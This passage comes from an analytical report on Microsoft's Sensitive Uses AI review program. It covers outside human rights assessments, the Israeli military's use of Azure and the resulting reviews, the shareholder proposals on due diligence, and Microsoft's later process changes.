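The five products are a small and unrepresentative selection from more than 1,900 submissions. All are Microsoft's own products and use generative AI. None is a custom solution, although custom solutions make up a large share of the caseload. None comes from banking, hiring or policing, where someone could lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of an AI system. Customer confidentiality may explain some of these gaps, but Microsoft could describe a case without naming the customer, as it did with the prison on its training page.

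The 2026 report also links to four case studies, on a small model for operating computers, a service for building agents, a browsing agent, and memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft presents them as examples of its risk management and pre-release reviews in general, and the report doesn't identify them as Sensitive Uses cases.

All five products reached users. In its accounts of the program in the three transparency reports, Microsoft doesn't mention refusing, delaying or withdrawing any project because of a Sensitive Uses review. The closest examples are the phased releases of Cowork and Copilot Health, which most people couldn't use at first. But Microsoft presents these as a way to gather feedback and doesn't say that reviewers delayed a launch.

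Microsoft has refused some requests, such as the California police request for face recognition. Reviewers may also stop projects less visibly, if a team hears what the requirements would be and gives up. Microsoft has not published the number of refused or abandoned projects in these accounts, so it is impossible to tell whether reviewers approve nearly everything or regularly stop projects.

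## What outside assessments have found

Shareholder groups critical of Microsoft and law firms hired by the company have both examined how it handles the misuse of its technology. They looked mainly at its human rights due diligence, the broader process by which a company looks for and tries to reduce harm to people from its business. Nothing they have published evaluates a Sensitive Uses review, even though human rights are one of the program's three criteria.

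### The 2023 assessment of police and immigration technology

In June 2021, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed a shareholder proposal about Microsoft's government contracts. The order asked for an independent study of how the company's products might harm Black and Indigenous people and other people of color. It withdrew the proposal that October, when Microsoft agreed to a study.

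*A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) examines how the products that Microsoft licensed to US police and immigration authorities may harm people's rights. Microsoft hired and paid the law firm Foley Hoag to do the assessment, and the firm said it kept its independence over the research and content.

The assessors worked from March 2022 to April 2023. They read internal documents, spent three days at Microsoft's headquarters and gathered the views of more than fifty people. These included representatives of 35 outside organizations and eleven senior Microsoft executives from groups such as the Office of Responsible AI. The assessors did not read any contracts between Microsoft and government agencies. The shareholders had wanted the study to cover the military, but the assessors left it out after Microsoft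 objected that including it would make the study too broad.

The assessors therefore had access to the office that runs Sensitive Uses, but they never mention the program in their report. They list several requirements of the 2022 Responsible AI Standard, including the check for restricted uses, but not the duty to report a sensitive use.

The assessors also found that Microsoft's teams did not typically follow a formal process to identify human rights risks. The company relied on legal staff attached to each business group to notice problems and pass them on. This is hard to reconcile with Sensitive Uses, which by then had written criteria and hundreds of completed cases. The assessors may have been describing only the legal department's human rights work, which also covers cloud services that involve no AI. They do not say whether the human rights team and the Sensitive Uses team shared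 information about the same customer.

The assessors judged Microsoft's responsibility using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in harm.

| Company's role | What the company should do | Assessors' conclusion about Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it, and help remedy it | No evidence of this |
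| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the rest, and help remedy it | No, although they called the question "a close one" for one police system |
| It is directly linked to the harm through its business | Try to prevent or reduce it | Possibly, for general cloud services; yes, for systems developed with police that enable abuses |

The distinction between general and custom products matters for Sensitive Uses, which reviews many custom projects. The assessors' main example of custom work was the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft developed with the New York police in 2012. It combines camera feeds, emergency calls, arrest records and data from license plate readers. Microsoft agreed to give the police 30 percent of the revenue from sales to other customers. But Microsoft built the system five years before the Sensitive Uses program began, so the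 example can't be used to judge how well the program handles such projects.

The fifteenth of the 23 recommendations is the most relevant to the Sensitive Uses program. Smith and colleagues suggested that, for uses with the greatest risk of serious discriminatory harm, Microsoft re-examine the checks it made at the time of review to see whether staff had followed the Standard and whether anything was missing. If Microsoft did this for Sensitive Uses cases, it would have an audit of its past decisions. They also suggested a database of checks on high-risk products and those products' good and bad effects, which would help reviewers learn whether their earlier predictions were right.

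### Open MIC's objections

The assessors interviewed Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders of technology companies and helped develop the 2021 proposal. In *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, Open MIC supported the recommendations but called the results "extremely disappointing".

Open MIC's main objection was that the assessors had ignored guidance from the B-Tech Project, in which the UN human rights office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to harm by designing, promoting or selling a product in a way that makes the harm more likely. Relevant factors include whether the company enabled the harm, gave users an incentive to cause it, or failed to act on a risk it should have known about. Open MIC argued that the assessors might have reached a different conclusion if they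 had worked through these factors. If they had found that Microsoft contributed to harm, the company would have been responsible for helping to remedy it.

The assessors used a similar list from John Ruggie, the chief drafter of the Guiding Principles, so the UN guidance would not have given them an entirely new test. But Open MIC has a good point about how the assessors applied it, because they accepted that Microsoft's products make surveillance easier and that the company knew about systematic police abuses. Both facts suggest contribution under either list. The assessors also gave weight to the police systems' legitimate purpose and Microsoft's efforts to reduce harm. They thought building such a system was more like lending money for a lawful project than building an abusive detention camp.

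Open MIC also rejected the assessors' comparison of cloud services to building materials. One important weakness of the comparison is that a cloud provider keeps running its service and can switch it off, while a company that sells steel for a bridge usually has no control over the steel afterward.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft used that power in 2025 in a dispute over Azure, its cloud computing platform. Early that year, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military was relying on Microsoft technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft conducted an internal review led by lawyers and hired an outside law firm to gather more facts.

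In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms of service. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing for investors from Ekō, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and two other groups, quotes the announcement and criticizes Microsoft for not naming the law firm involved or publishing the firm's full report. Microsoft also acknowledged that it lacked "visibility" into what customers did with its software on their own servers, according to a later shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group.

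In August 2025, The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, reports that the review found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including information about the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

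In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The ministry remained a customer.

Investors have sometimes overstated this finding. In *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report*, Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) wrote that Microsoft had confirmed the storage of calls obtained through mass surveillance. But the group was quoting Microsoft's description of The Guardian's allegation. Microsoft has not disclosed which parts of that allegation the evidence supported.

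The two sides also disagree about whether Microsoft could have discovered the problem itself. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, credited The Guardian with information that the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. But according to the investor briefing, the newspaper relied partly on Microsoft's own internal documents. The second review supports the investors, because Covington found its evidence in Microsoft's business records without opening any of the ministry's files. However, Covington was checking a specific allegation and knew where to look.

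The investors questioned Covington's independence too, because it had long worked for Microsoft and Smith was once a partner there. In 2020, Covington also investigated AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company that Microsoft had invested in. It found that AnyVision's technology was not used for mass surveillance, but Microsoft sold its stake anyway. These ties are a reason for caution, but in the Azure case Covington's findings were less favorable to Microsoft than those of the first review.

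Cutting off the services may have had little effect on the surveillance. Microsoft notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Foley Hoag's assessors had warned that US agencies could likewise replace Microsoft with a supplier that cared less about human rights.

Neither Microsoft's summary nor the investors' documents show that a Sensitive Uses review of the ministry's projects took place or was required. Microsoft discusses its terms of service, its code of conduct for AI customers and its checks before signing national security contracts, but does not mention the program. The dispute is therefore evidence about Microsoft's wider human rights checks, but not about Sensitive Uses.

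### What Microsoft changed

After its investigation, Covington suggested improvements to Microsoft's processes. In June 2026, the company described work in five areas:

- It is changing the review that takes place before it signs contracts for national security work.
- It is reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review how its policies on acceptable use apply as projects or political conditions change, and it is reconsidering what should trigger extra checks.
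- It will give employees more guidance on these policies and on when to escalate a question.
- It has added a "Trusted Technology Review" section to its internal complaints portal, where employees can report concerns anonymously.

The third change addresses the most serious weakness, since a check before signing can't catch a customer who later starts using the service for something else. Microsoft does not say whether any of these checks will lead to Sensitive Uses reviews. The portal accepts concerns about breaches of company policy on developing and deploying technology, so employees should be able to use it to raise a sensitive use that their colleagues did not report.

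Investor Advocates for Social Justice called the steps vague and objected that Microsoft had announced most of them before its December 2025 shareholder meeting. Microsoft had described the portal and some improvements to its human rights checks a month before the meeting, in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025).

In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) also raised the concern that Microsoft's firing of four employees who took part in protests over Gaza might discourage others from reporting problems. Microsoft says its policy against retaliation covers reports made through the portal. Protesting is different from filing an internal report, but a worried employee may still not want to rely on the policy.

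### The shareholder proposal and the board's reply

In July 2025, before the phone call story appeared, 59 shareholders filed a proposal asking Microsoft's board to report publicly on how well its human rights due diligence prevented, identified and addressed customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. They later cited the Unit 8200 case as proof of gaps, because journalists had found the problem before Microsoft's own checks did.

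They also described a case in China, where Landasoft, a surveillance company linked to the repression of Uyghurs, registered for Azure in 2018 through a self-service portal. Microsoft retired the portal in 2021. The shareholders' sources do not connect this case to Sensitive Uses either. But any process that begins with an employee's report could miss customers who sign up online, because they may never speak to an employee.

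The board opposed the proposal. It described Microsoft's due diligence as "longstanding" and "robust", said it followed the UN principles and other international standards, and pointed to existing third-party evaluations, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The board may have had several evaluations in mind, but the Foley Hoag assessment does not answer this proposal well, because it excluded military business and individual contracts. Foley Hoag had suggested a separate study of Microsoft's military relationships, but the investors found no public confirmation that Microsoft had carried one out.

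GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, supported the proposal and that its competitor Glass Lewis opposed it. Shareholders rejected it in December 2025, with 26.34 percent of votes in favor, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*.

The lead filer and 55 others submitted the proposal again in 2026. They argued that Microsoft's June summary dealt with one military unit, while they had asked about the whole process. They also cited reports that US immigration authorities had greatly increased their use of Microsoft's cloud. According to IPJC, Microsoft responded to those reports that it did not believe the authorities were using its cloud for mass surveillance. Shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026.

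### The generative AI assessment and the ISO certificate

Microsoft's 2024 human rights impact assessment of generative AI covers technology that Sensitive Uses reviewers often see. Microsoft has published an executive summary and says outside experts typically conduct its formal assessments of this kind. Such a study can identify risks that many products share, but it does not test whether reviewers made the right decision about a particular project.

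Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Before granting one, an outside auditor checks whether an organization has a suitable system for setting AI policies, assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting problems. Companies normally pay for these audits themselves. The certificate means that the management system behind Copilot met the standard, but it does not show that every answer Copilot gives is safe or accurate, that Microsoft's other products meet the standard, or that any Sensitive Uses decision was sound.
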